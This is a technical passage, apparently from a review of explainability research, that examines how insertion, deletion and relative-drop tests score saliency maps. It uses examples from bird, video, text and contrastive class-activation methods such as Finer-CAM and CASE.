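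*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) runs insertion and deletion on the target's raw logit to exclude the other classes' scores. The raw logit can't replace the difference, because it gives the wing no extra credit for being discriminative, as in the grosbeak example. Rankings A and B then score the same, while C is still heavily penalized.

Stopping early helps C because its mistake comes further down the ranking. After one patch, A and C are identical on both tests. After three, C is ahead of B on deletion, 0.53 against 0.58, but over the full run it is far behind. On insertion, C loses its lead over B when the second patch appears, because B then shows two body patches and C shows only the wing and some background. *Saliency-R1* uses a shortened test like this, and Zhang and colleagues mask only the top 5 or 10% for their relative drop.

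### When either part is enough

A broad map can beat a narrow one when evidence is shared, and also when it is redundant, as in the photograph of two goldfish. Suppose now that the classifier gives the target a probability of 0.9 when the head, the wing or both are visible, and 0.05 when neither is. The other eight patches have no effect.

| Place of head and wing in the ranking | Insertion | Deletion |
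|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| First and last | 0.86 | 0.86 |

In the insertion test, the top-ranked patch raises the probability to 0.9 and no later patch can raise it further, so the other part's rank doesn't affect the score. In the deletion test, the probability stays at 0.9 until both parts are gone, so the score rises by 0.085 for each place the second part drops in the ranking.

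The pattern reverses if the classifier outputs 0.9 only when the head and wing are both visible. The deletion score is then 0.09 for either ranking, because removing the top-ranked patch is enough to lose the prediction. The insertion score is 0.77 when the two parts rank first and second, and 0.09 when they rank first and last.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove a general, logical form of this relationship in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. A set of features is sufficient if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. The paper shows that any minimal set whose change can alter the prediction is a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient sets, meaning that it includes at least one feature from each of them and no unnecessary ones. The same holds with the two kinds of set exchanged. If the head and the wing are each sufficient,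 the only way to change the prediction is to remove both. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) illustrates the reverse case, in which features 2 and 3 are sufficient only together and changing either one can alter the prediction.

The theorem does not carry over exactly to masked photographs. Masking tests only one replacement for the hidden pixels, so a region that seems sufficient when the rest is black may not be sufficient when the rest is something else. Kelly and Chockler show a ladybug that a network recognised from the full photograph and from a small set of its pixels. When they added a handful of further pixels from the photograph to the small set, the label changed to a newt. A deletion run can therefore lose the prediction without touching every sufficient region, so hitting them all is a good guide to when the prediction will be lost, but not a strict requirement.

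### Images with several sufficient regions

Redundancy matters for the tests only if it is common. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that some photographs had insertion and deletion curves that did not match, which was noticed during work on a method for optimised masks. In a picture of a school bus, a small patch was enough for a confident classification, but removing that patch did not lower the confidence.

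Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for such cases systematically. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a 7 by 7 grid and looked for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence with everything else masked. Trying all $2^{49}$ combinations is impossible, so they used a beam search, which grows several promising sets one patch at a time and keeps the best. For VGG, the search found sets of ten or fewer patches on 80% of the images. When the patches were chosen from a Grad-CAM map instead, ten were enough on only about half.

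They also report an average of about two sufficient regions per image if the regions may not overlap, and about five if they may share one patch. These averages make multiple regions seem too common, since another table in the same paper shows only one region in 79% of images without overlap and in 59% with one shared patch. The two tables are also inconsistent, because one gives two as the most frequent number of regions and the other gives one. The 2021 overview reports a more modest figure, with more than one region in about 30% of images when one shared patch is allowed.

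Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, object that Shitole and colleagues count a region by its target probability alone, even if the network would label it as something else. The objection matters little at the usual 90% threshold, where Chockler and colleagues found that 94% of the ImageNet regions did get the original label. It matters when the threshold is close to zero, a setting Chockler and colleagues chose for their own comparison.

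Their search also does not use a fixed grid. It moves a circular window over the picture, enlarges it until the visible pixels get the original label, and then discards the unneeded pixels. The regions it found on ResNet50 do not overlap. Of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, 48% had at least two regions that each kept 90% of the original confidence. When a region only had to get the right label, at any confidence, 92% of the photographs had at least two.

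The 48% is more relevant to insertion and deletion, because the tests track probability and a network can give the correct label with a very low probability. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a network recognised a washbasin from a small region with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph. Across their datasets and networks, about 4% of the pixels were enough for the label on average. They needed about 53% for a set that was sufficient for the label, changed the label when removed, and also matched the original confidence. Part of that 53% is not supporting evidence, because the confidence had to match to four decimal places and some of the added pixels lowered it.

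A sufficient region can lie outside the object. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "racket", in which two regions containing parts of the racket were each sufficient, with a confidence of about 0.23. A region of the player's shorts was also sufficient, with a confidence of 0.25. A deletion run on this picture may have to remove the shorts before the prediction fails, so a map that covers only the racket, even all of it, could get a poor score. Redundancy favours maps that cover all the sufficient regions, which a map of the whole object does only when those regions are parts of the object.

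Searches for a small sufficient mask can have the same problem. *What Pixels Are Enough?*, which optimises such masks, points out that information at a sensitive pixel may also be present elsewhere in the image. Once a mask contains one copy, a penalty on its size favours leaving out the other. One remedy is to report several regions per image. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) does this with irregular segments instead of a grid, blurring everything outside the region. But insertion and deletion need a single ranking of all the pixels, which cannot show that either of two parts would be enough.

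The amount of redundancy also depends on the network. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) applied the grid search to 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with a blurred baseline. The paper calls a network disjunctive if any of several small sets of patches is enough for a confident prediction, and compositional if it builds its confidence jointly from many patches. LeViT-256, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network, had 12.6 sufficient sets per image, averaging 5.5 patches each. Swin-T, a transformer trained without such imitation, had 8.9 sets, averaging 8.0 patches each. These counts include overlapping sets, so they do not show how many independent sets of patches are sufficient for a prediction.

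To measure how gradually confidence fades, Jiang and colleagues removed patches from the sufficient sets one by one and counted the subsets that kept at least half of the original confidence. ResNet50 had about 300 such subsets per image and Swin-T about 7,300. They traced much of the difference to normalisation, the step that rescales a network's internal signals. Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, was associated with less compositional behaviour. VGG19 and ResNet50 only partly fit the disjunctive label because they had fewer sufficient sets than most of the transformers.

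If real networks behave like the two invented classifiers, a narrow map should lose more on deletion when the network is disjunctive and more on insertion when it is compositional. Jiang and colleagues mostly used insertion to compare maps across networks, so their results do not test this prediction. But the same map of a bird's wing could plausibly score well on one network and badly on another, even if the wing were the most important part for both.

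## Video explanations and the advantage of larger masks

Vasu and colleagues claim to prove that insertion favours larger masks and that deletion does not. If they are right, insertion would favour whole objects almost automatically, since a mask of a whole bird is larger than one of its wing. But in the ten-patch example, extra area helped only when it contained evidence.

### One mask for where, one for when

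The classifiers in the study take eight frames of video and name the action. On two of the three datasets, they predict a verb and a noun, such as "put down" and "plate". An ordinary saliency map mixes the evidence for the two, so Vasu and colleagues search for a separate mask for each. The appearance mask marks the pixels that must stay sharp for the classifier to keep predicting the same noun when everything else is heavily blurred. The motion mask marks the frames the classifier needs to predict the verb. Every other frame is replaced with a copy of the nearest marked frame, which stops the movement. In a clip labelled "pour water", the motion mask keeps two of the eight frames, both showing a hand at the tap above a pot.

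Both masks are near-binary. The search starts with soft values and pushes them towards 0 or 1 over 500 steps. It penalises area only above a set budget, so a mask can end up much smaller than the budget allows. STEP, an earlier method for video, also penalises masks that are too small, so its masks tend to fill their budget.

The insertion and deletion tests run separately for each mask. For the appearance mask, insertion sharpens the clip's pixels and deletion blurs them, both in the order given by the mask, and each test tracks the noun's probability.

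### The two propositions

The proof compares a small mask covering a fraction $a_1$ of the pixels with a larger one covering $a_2$. Both rank pixels in the same order, but the small mask ranks fewer of them. The pixels outside a mask are tied at zero, and the software breaks these ties the same way for both masks.

Let $C(\alpha)$ be the target probability once a fraction $\alpha$ of the pixels is sharp. Vasu and colleagues call a mask of area $a$ faithful if its insertion curve satisfies three axioms:

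1. $C$ never falls as more pixels appear.
2. Up to $a$, the curve is concave, so each new pixel adds no more than the one before it.
3. From $a$ onwards the curve is flat, and it jumps to the original probability only when the last pixel arrives.

The third axiom is the strongest. It makes everything outside the mask worthless until the picture is complete.

Proposition 4 concerns insertion. If both masks are faithful, and the larger mask's curve climbs with a slope of at least $\sigma > 0$ between $a_1$ and $a_2$, then

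$$\text{Ins}_2 - \text{Ins}_1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,(a_2-a_1)^2$$

The proof compares the curves over three intervals. Up to $a_1$, both masks reveal the same pixels, so the curves coincide. Between $a_1$ and $a_2$, the smaller mask's curve is flat, by the third axiom, while the larger mask's curve rises. The gap between them contains a triangle with base $a_2-a_1$ and height $\sigma(a_2-a_1)$, whose area is the bound. Beyond $a_2$, the larger mask's curve is at least as high as the smaller mask's, but the bound excludes any gain there.

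Proposition 5 concerns deletion. Suppose that blurring the small mask's pixels lowers the probability to that of a fully blurred clip by the time $a_1$ is reached. The larger mask removes the same pixels in the same order up to that point, so its curve reaches that probability at the same point. Neither curve can then fall further or rise again, so the two deletion scores are equal.

The main text calls the margin in Proposition 4 "linear in the area gap", but the formula is quadratic, so halving the gap divides the bound by four. The stretch that the proof leaves out would supply a linear term. Under the axioms, the curves would stay at least $\sigma(a_2-a_1)$ apart from $a_2$ to the end, which raises the bound to

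$$\sigma\,(a_2-a_1)\left(1-\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\right)$$

For masks of 10% and 20% with $\sigma = 1$, the published bound is 0.005 and the fuller one is 0.085.

### A conflict between the axioms

Both bounds assume that two masks of different sizes can satisfy the axioms together, and in practice they can't. Just before the end of an insertion run, all the pixels but one are sharp, whichever mask set the order. If the same pixel comes last for both masks, the classifier receives the same image and must give the same probability. By the third axiom, the small mask's curve is still at the height it had at $a_1$, and the larger mask's curve is still at the height it had at $a_2$, so these heights must be equal. But the curves also agreed at $a_1$, so the larger mask's curve cannot have risen between $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $\sigma$ cannot be positive.

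The only exception is when the small mask's last pixel lies in the area that only the larger mask covers. The two nearly complete pictures would then differ in only two pixels, and the larger mask's whole lead would depend on them. Such a classifier is mathematically possible, but it would not resemble a real one.

The triangle argument still holds if the third axiom is relaxed to require only that the small mask's curve stay flat as far as $a_2$. But it does not show that the larger mask leads because of its size. In the ten-patch example, if ties are broken by ranking the background ahead of the body, extending a mask from the wing to the whole bird greatly improves both scores, while extending it further to include three background patches changes neither.

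The two propositions reach different conclusions because Proposition 4 assumes that the small mask leaves out useful pixels, while Proposition 5 assumes that it leaves out none. If the small mask holds all the evidence, the two insertion curves coincide as well. If it does not, a larger mask can also improve the deletion score.

Vasu and colleagues also argue informally that a larger mask gains area under the curve because the test is still revealing its unimportant pixels while confidence is high. But every insertion run continues until the whole clip is sharp, so once a small mask has restored the confidence, it stays equally high for the rest of the run. At every step, the test has also revealed the same number of pixels for both masks.

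### Growing a mask on purpose

Vasu and colleagues acknowledge that no real method meets their axioms exactly, so they also tested the size effect without the third axiom. They built artificial masks by taking a fixed share of positions from a gradient-based ranking and the rest at random, then enlarged each mask from 5% to 60% of the clip.

| Share taken from the ranking | Insertion at 5% and 60% | Deletion at 5% and 60% |
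|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.282, 0.328 | 0.268, 0.236 |
| 50% | 0.303, 0.444 | 0.252, 0.224 |
| 90% | 0.314, 0.505 | 0.242, 0.218 |

Insertion improved more than deletion in every row, which is better evidence for an asymmetry than the proof. But deletion also improved, by 9 to 12% across the five shares tested, so in practice deletion scores also depend on size.

The experiment also does not isolate size. With a share of 90%, the small mask takes 4.5% of the clip's positions from the ranking and the large one takes 54%, so the amount of useful ranking grows with the area. Area alone does not explain the higher insertion score, because the mostly random masks gained 16%, against 61% for the masks with the highest share. A completely random mask would gain nothing from growing, since with random tie-breaking its order is random at any size. More likely, insertion benefits more than deletion when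 a map ranks a large part of the picture sensibly.

The paper limits its claim to near-binary masks and notes that the effect does not arise in the same form for continuous maps. A continuous map usually still ranks the pixels outside its brightest region, so even a narrow map need not leave most of the image tied. The argument therefore applies to Grad-CAM only where Grad-CAM has set large areas to zero, and it hardly applies to RISE.

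### Scores on kitchen videos

The largest comparison used 9,385 video segments from EPIC-Kitchens-55, filmed from the cook's point of view. These are the appearance results for TSM, a video network built on ResNet50. Extremal Perturbation is the fixed-area variant of Fong and Vedaldi's masks, and Unified Mask is the new method with one mask instead of two.

| Method | Pixels kept | Insertion | Deletion | Clips that keep their label |
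|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two masks | 10.3% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 97% |
| Unified Mask | 21.1% | 0.59 | 0.22 | 99% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 50.4% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 58% |
| STEP | 66.1% | 0.57 | 0.23 | 94% |

The last column gives the share of clips whose top label survives when only the masked area is sharp.

The insertion score depends on more than mask size. Extremal Perturbation keeps half of the pixels but scores lowest, below a mask a fifth of its size. Unified Mask scores higher than STEP with less than a third of the pixels. On TimeSformer, a video transformer, Extremal Perturbation again scores lower than the much smaller Unified Mask, at 0.31 against 0.39. Judging by the last column, this may be because Extremal Perturbation often keeps the wrong half of the picture.

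The two-mask method loses to Unified Mask and STEP on insertion but ranks first on deletion. Vasu and colleagues attribute the insertion result to the size of the method's masks and treat deletion as the primary measure. Their explanation may be partly right, but the test conditions also differ. They test the appearance mask with the frames outside the motion mask frozen. On this dataset the motion mask keeps about two frames in eight, whereas the other three methods in the table have all eight. With little movement left in the clip, the classifier may have less information at every step, which would lower the insertion score and improve the deletion score. When they added a motion mask to STEP and Extremal Perturbation, deletion improved by 0.03 for each, while insertion changed by only 0.01. Those motion masks kept far more of the frames, so the effect on the two-mask method could be larger.

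In another experiment, on 20 clips from Something-Something V2, a collection of short hand actions, they weakened the penalty that ties the two masks together. The appearance deletion score fell to 0.018, which looks excellent, but the motion mask had collapsed and the insertion score was only 0.105. They conclude that a low deletion score is not by itself evidence of a good explanation.

### Broad maps in other studies

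Results from still images are mixed. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) compared maps for networks that label every pixel of a photograph, and they report that insertion "tends to favor broader maps". On SBD, one of their two datasets, a method related to Grad-CAM had the highest insertion gain (0.281), and a method that masks squares of a grid had the lowest (0.097). The order was the same on the other dataset.

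The insertion test restores the top-ranked 20% of the target region onto a plain canvas in a single step, so a broad map reveals no more pixels than a narrow one. The experiments did not vary breadth separately from the attribution method. The grid method measures how far confidence falls when a square is removed, which is nearly a deletion test, and it ranked first on deletion. Its insertion gain may therefore be low because evidence can be necessary for high confidence without being sufficient to produce it. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.196 for the leading method on SBD.

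Sun and Liò (2025), in *Multi-Head Explainer*, found the reverse on both tests. They added modules to ResNet18 and ResNet34 that produce maps spread over most of an object. Compared with Grad-CAM, these maps restored confidence more slowly during insertion but made it drop faster during deletion. Sun and Liò credit the faster drop to secondary features that Grad-CAM's compact maps may overlook. That would make sense if the evidence is redundant, as in the photograph of two goldfish. On 200 chest X-rays of tuberculosis, however, *GRAPE* (2026) reports a deletion score 3.1 percentage points higher, and therefore worse, for its diffuse maps. The networks stayed confident throughout, with average scores above 0.92, so the deletion test was hardly able to distinguish the maps.

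*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) says that the tests reward concentrating on the few pixels to which the model is most sensitive. The paper introduces a bird classifier that scores whole parts, and for these tests it spreads each part's score evenly over that part's pixels. On 200 bird photographs, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score, 9.1 on a scale where the intact image's confidence is 100. SOP, which explains its decisions through groups of features, had the best insertion score, 93.8.

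The other results in the paper show no consistent relationship between breadth and score. ProtoPFormer's regions cover 41% of the image, compared with 21% for SOP, yet ProtoPFormer has the second-best insertion score, 88.4. ProtoViT has the smallest regions, at 16%, and one of the worst deletion scores, 48.1. Each of these part-based methods explains its own classifier, so the differences in score also reflect how easily each network's confidence drops. The remark about concentration is a reasonable interpretation, but Tomczyk and colleagues did not test it by changing the breadth of a map.

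The findings are compatible because concentration and breadth affect different parts of the ranking. A dispersed map scores worse if it mixes weak pixels with the strongest ones at the top, while a near-binary mask scores worse if it leaves the remaining evidence tied with the background further down.

Redundant evidence can also make one map rank above another on one test and below it on the other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that two measures for text, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can likewise rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how far the probability falls when only the selected words remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those words are removed, so they resemble insertion and deletion stopped at a single point.

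### Writing a preferred size into the score

Some researchers add area to the score explicitly. Sun and Liò multiply the fall in confidence after masking by a weight that depends on $x$, the fraction of the image that the map covers:

$$f(x) = \frac{5x}{1+256x^5}$$

The weight peaks at 1 when the map covers a quarter of the image. The weighting changed the ranking on a set of blood-cell images. Grad-CAM had the larger unweighted drop, 0.777 against 0.721 for the new method, but after weighting the new method scored 0.189 and Grad-CAM 0.111.

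*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) proposes the Compact Activation Score, which is higher for maps that have a strong effect from a small area. If a map shrank from 25% of the image to 5% without losing any of its effect, this score would rise, while Sun and Liò's weight would fall from 1 to 0.25. Faithfulness doesn't justify favouring either smaller or larger maps, because the evidence a network uses may be small or large.

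### Keeping the same number of words

A bias towards larger maps is easier to demonstrate in measures where the map determines how much of the input is kept. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this kind of bias in two measures for language models. Both use a word's saliency score as a probability. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with that probability and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. Soft comprehensiveness removes each word with that probability and measures how far the output moves. A method that gives high scores to many words therefore keeps more text in the first test and removes more in the second.

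On film reviews explained with a Llama model, the expected number of retained words ranged from 8 to 80 across methods. Random scores retained 80 words and had the second-best soft sufficiency, 0.132. Huang and Chan's own method retained 62 words and had the best, 0.138. No other method scored above 0.089. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking each word's internal representation, retained 8 words and had the lowest score, 0.032.

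Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the average over the $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

All methods then keep the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. On the film reviews, the random map dropped to last place in soft sufficiency with both models, Llama and Mistral, and Value Zeroing moved up to first or second.

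The correction works less well for soft comprehensiveness. Averaged over five datasets, random scores still beat at least two of the real attribution methods for every model. Equalising the amount of text removes one unfair advantage, but the measure still does not reliably score informed maps above random ones.

Standard insertion and deletion don't have this flaw, since every map reveals or removes the same number of pixels or words at each step. Huang and Chan also ran these tests on text, changing 5% of the words at a time and recording how often the predicted label flipped. Their method did worse on these tests than on their own measures, particularly on insertion. They attribute this to its dense maps, in which a little noise can swap the order of words with similar scores.

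They also tried a sparser version of the same method. With Llama, the sparser maps did better on both tests. The flip rate fell from 0.175 to 0.158 for insertion, where lower is better in this version of the test, and rose from 0.269 to 0.284 for deletion, where higher is better. With Mistral, the sparse and dense maps differed by about 0.002 or less. This comparison changes only the density of the maps, and the denser maps had almost no advantage on either test.

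## Explaining the difference between similar species

Enlarging a map or making it sparser also changes which evidence it contains, so experiments on size cannot show what happens when a map gives less weight to the parts that similar species share. Finer-CAM comes closer to a controlled test because it changes only the quantity that an existing class activation method explains. The emphasis then moves from features that support the Blue Grosbeak to features that separate it from the Grandala. Zhang and colleagues ran the deletion test on maps made with and without this change.

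### Why two species get nearly the same map

In a network whose last layer averages the feature maps, the logit of class $c$ is, apart from a constant,

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_k^{ij}$$

where $A_k^{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that the classifier gives to feature map $k$ for class $c$. If one activation rises slightly, the logit rises by $w_k^c/Z$ times that amount, whatever the position. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c/Z$ everywhere, and so is its average. Grad-CAM uses this average to weight the feature map:

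$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The factor $1/Z$ is the same for every feature map and does not affect the ranking of pixels.

The activations depend on the photograph but not on the class, so Grad-CAM maps of one photograph for two classes can differ only through the classifier's weights. Zhang and colleagues compared these weights across all pairs of classes and found that similarity was low on average, but that each class had a few others with very similar weights.

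### Subtracting the rival's logit

Finer-CAM explains $y^c - \gamma y^d$ instead of $y^c$, where $d$ is a rival class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the new weights are

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

The method needs no photograph of the rival, because the classifier already has a logit for it.

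An invented example with two feature maps shows the effect. One map responds to blue plumage and the other to the grosbeak's wing colour.

| Feature map | Grosbeak weight | Grandala weight | Result, γ = 0 | Result, γ = 0.6 | Result, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue body | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wing colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both feature maps are equally active, the body ranks first until $\gamma$ reaches 0.5, and the wing ranks first above that. At $\gamma = 1$ the body has no weight and ties with the background.

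Zhang and colleagues use 0.6 by default and average the result over three similar classes. For a single rival, the explained quantity can be rewritten as

$$y^c - 0.6\,y^d = 0.4\,y^c + 0.6\,(y^c - y^d)$$

The default map therefore mixes a plain map with a fully contrastive one. Shared parts fade but can stay above the background. In the ten-patch example, the best and worst rankings differed in whether shared parts stayed above the background.

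The subtraction has to happen before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Suppose a patch of background counts 1 against the grosbeak and 3 against the Grandala. Finer-CAM gives it $-1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 0.8$, so the patch appears in the map even though it lowers the grosbeak's logit. Subtracting one finished map from the other would give zero, because the patch is already zero in both. Zhang and colleagues show that subtracting finished maps gives noisy results.

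The region Finer-CAM marks also depends on which similar species it compares the bird with. In a photograph of an Andean Siskin, Grad-CAM marks the yellow neck and chest, but the similar species are also partly yellow. Finer-CAM marks the wing for a comparison with the Patagonian Sierra Finch, the head for the Canary and the back for the Bananaquit.

### Relative drop

Zhang and colleagues test such maps with relative drop, the measure applied earlier to the ten-patch bird. With $c$ for the target class, $d$ for its most similar class and stars for the probabilities after masking, it is

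$$\text{RD} = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

Rearranging the terms gives $(p^c - p^d) - (p^c_\star - p^d_\star)$, the target's lead before masking minus its lead afterwards. The value exceeds the original lead if the rival scores higher than the target after masking.

Applied to the earlier classifier of 200 species, which gave the grosbeak 73% and the Grandala 27%, the formula gives the following results.

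| What goes missing | Fall in grosbeak probability | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| The wing | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| A patch of body | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The whole body | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The ordinary fall in probability ranks the whole body above the wing. Relative drop ranks the wing higher, because the Grandala's probability jumps to 72% when the wing is deleted.

But relative drop still gives the body a third of a point. Although the body adds equally to both logits, removing it raises the probabilities of the other 198 species, which shrinks the grosbeak's lead in probability. A mask that made the picture unrecognisable would also score well, because it would erase the whole lead. Using the difference between the two logits would avoid this flaw.

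### Results on birds, cars, aircraft and fish

The experiments used five photograph datasets with many similar classes: Birds-525, CUB-200, Cars, Aircraft and 414 fish species from FishVista. The team trained a linear classifier on top of each of two frozen networks, CLIP and DINOv2. They added the comparison to Grad-CAM, Layer-CAM and Score-CAM. Layer-CAM weights every position in a feature map separately, while Score-CAM weights a feature map by its effect on the logit when the map is used as a mask.

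These are the Grad-CAM results. Each cell gives the plain map's score, then the score with Finer-CAM. Relative drop is for the top 5% of pixels.

| Dataset | Deletion, CLIP | Relative drop, CLIP | Deletion, DINOv2 | Relative drop, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.079, 0.076 | 0.174, 0.192 | 0.252, 0.250 | 0.041, 0.049 |
| CUB-200 | 0.024, 0.024 | 0.101, 0.112 | 0.171, 0.165 | 0.124, 0.151 |
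| Cars | 0.024, 0.024 | 0.055, 0.060 | 0.088, 0.091 | 0.222, 0.243 |
| Aircraft | 0.039, 0.039 | 0.097, 0.113 | 0.178, 0.178 | 0.242, 0.270 |
| FishVista | 0.037, 0.039 | 0.177, 0.193 | 0.132, 0.135 | 0.206, 0.224 |

Relative drop improved in 29 of the 30 combinations of dataset, network and method. The exception was Score-CAM on Birds-525 with DINOv2, where relative drop fell from 0.042 to 0.036. Deletion scores hardly changed.

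With CLIP, the deletion scores may have been too close to zero to change much. They averaged 0.024 on CUB-200, which means that the target's probability was close to zero for most of the run. The classifier also got only 58.4% of the photographs right. With DINOv2, the scores had more room to change, and they worsened in 11 of 15 comparisons, improved in two and stayed the same in two, though no change was larger than 0.006. The comparisons share photographs, so they are not independent.

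Even the improvement on Birds-525 with CLIP is doubtful. The main results list a deletion score of 0.076 for Finer-CAM, but the supplement lists 0.080 for what appears to be the same configuration, with the same relative drop of 0.192. Plain Grad-CAM scores 0.079, which is between the two.

Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing whole deletion curves is meaningless when the evidence is a fine detail. Simple arithmetic supports them. On CUB-200 with DINOv2, the relative drop at 5% grew by 0.027. Even if the target's probability had been 0.027 lower throughout the first 5% of deletion, the deletion score would have improved by only $0.05 \times 0.027$, about 0.001. The order in which the other 95% of the pixels are deleted easily outweighs such a gain.

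The paper shows that deletion scores barely differ between a map of the whole bird and a map of its distinguishing details. It reports no insertion scores, so it is not evidence that insertion penalises maps of the details.

### A measure that matches the method

Finer-CAM builds its maps from the target's lead over similar classes, and relative drop measures the target's lead over the most similar class, so some improvement on relative drop is almost guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this when they compare different rival classes on Birds-525.

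| Rival used to build the map | Deletion | Relative drop at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None (Grad-CAM) | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| Second prediction | 0.079 | 0.198 |
| Third prediction | 0.080 | 0.178 |
| Fourth prediction | 0.081 | 0.174 |
| Average of three | 0.076 | 0.192 |

They write that using the second prediction directly optimises relative drop. When the map uses the fourth prediction instead, it no longer outperforms Grad-CAM.

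Relative drop still has some value as a measure because Finer-CAM could have failed it. The map comes from the intact photograph, whereas relative drop requires new predictions on a masked one. A map of what separates a siskin from a canary also need not mark what separates a siskin from a finch. The result is good evidence that Finer-CAM finds what it is designed to find, but poor evidence that Grad-CAM fails at its own task.

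The localisation scores partly address the objection, because they do not involve the rival. The energy-based pointing game measures how much of a map's positive total lies inside a box around the object. On CUB-200 with CLIP, Finer-CAM raised this share from 0.582 to 0.629 for Grad-CAM and from 0.625 to 0.682 for Layer-CAM. On Cars, the gain for Grad-CAM was only 0.004.

But the box surrounds the whole bird, so a map of the entire body would score as well as a map of the wing. The higher scores show that less of the map lies on the background. CUB-200 also labels the locations of individual parts, which would have allowed a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues compared some of their maps with maps of named attributes, such as a crest or blue around the head, but they present these comparisons as examples and don't score them.

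Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) point out in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* that the pointing game also depends on where a method puts zero. On photographs of industrial defects, RISE ranked the defect above its surroundings as well as any method they tested. But it scored 0.031 on the pointing game, compared with 0.029 for a random map, because it gives positive values to the whole picture. Subtracting a rival's weights makes many values negative, and Grad-CAM discards negative values. That could raise the score even if the ranking is no better.

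### CASE and the overlap between classes

A second contrastive method provides a check that does not depend on relative drop. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, choose the rivals from the network's own mistakes, taking the three classes that it most often confuses with the target. They average the gradients of those classes into $\bar g$ and remove from the target's gradient $g$ whatever points in the same direction:

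$$g^{\perp} = g - \frac{\langle g, \bar g\rangle}{\lVert \bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

The fraction has the same role as $\gamma$, but its value depends on the classes. In the example of the two feature maps, with the Grandala as the only rival, the fraction equals 1 and the blue body disappears from the map entirely.

The paper also proposes a test of class sensitivity. The test compares a method's maps for the network's top two classes and measures what fraction of the top 5% of pixels the two maps share. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below one half. On ImageNet, CASE passed with all four convolutional networks, while Grad-CAM passed only with DenseNet.

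Grad-CAM's one success, on DenseNet, depended on the choice of layer. DenseNet's last convolutional layer had fewer than 20 active feature maps per class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. When Williamson and colleagues instead used the normalisation layer before the final averaging, Grad-CAM failed on DenseNet too.

Low overlap does not show that two maps are faithful, because two random maps would share about 5% of their top pixels and pass easily. If a network relies on the same blue body for both species, faithful maps of their logits should overlap.

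The other test in the paper removes the top 5% of pixels and records only the fall in the predicted class's probability, with a larger fall being better. This amounts to reading a deletion curve at a single early point.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
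| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |

The comparison with Grad-CAM is the fairest, because CASE is Grad-CAM with the shared direction removed. None of the four differences between the two methods is statistically significant. Removing shared evidence made the maps more specific to the class without a measurable loss on this test.

CASE did significantly worse than both Layer-CAM and Score-CAM on VGG. Williamson and colleagues suggest that masking a strongly active shared region can sometimes reduce confidence more than masking a discriminative one. That is plausible, but Layer-CAM and Score-CAM also differ from CASE in other ways. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but its table shows a smaller fall in confidence for Grad-CAM++ (0.102) than for CASE.

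### Faithful to the logit or to the difference

The case for the whole-object map follows from the formula for the logit. Changing the order of the two sums gives

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A_k^{ij}\right)$$

Up to a constant, the expression in brackets is the Grad-CAM map before the method discards negative values. Each position's value is exactly what that position adds to the logit. If the map covers the grosbeak's whole body, the whole body contributed to the logit. The map shows contributions to the logit rather than to the decision between two species, so it is not a failure just because the Grandala would have received a similar one.

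The part map can be justified just as directly. With $\gamma = 1$, the same calculation divides the difference $y^c - y^d$ among the positions. A network predicts the class with the highest logit, so this difference determines which of the two birds it predicts. Evidence that raises both logits equally does not affect the result.

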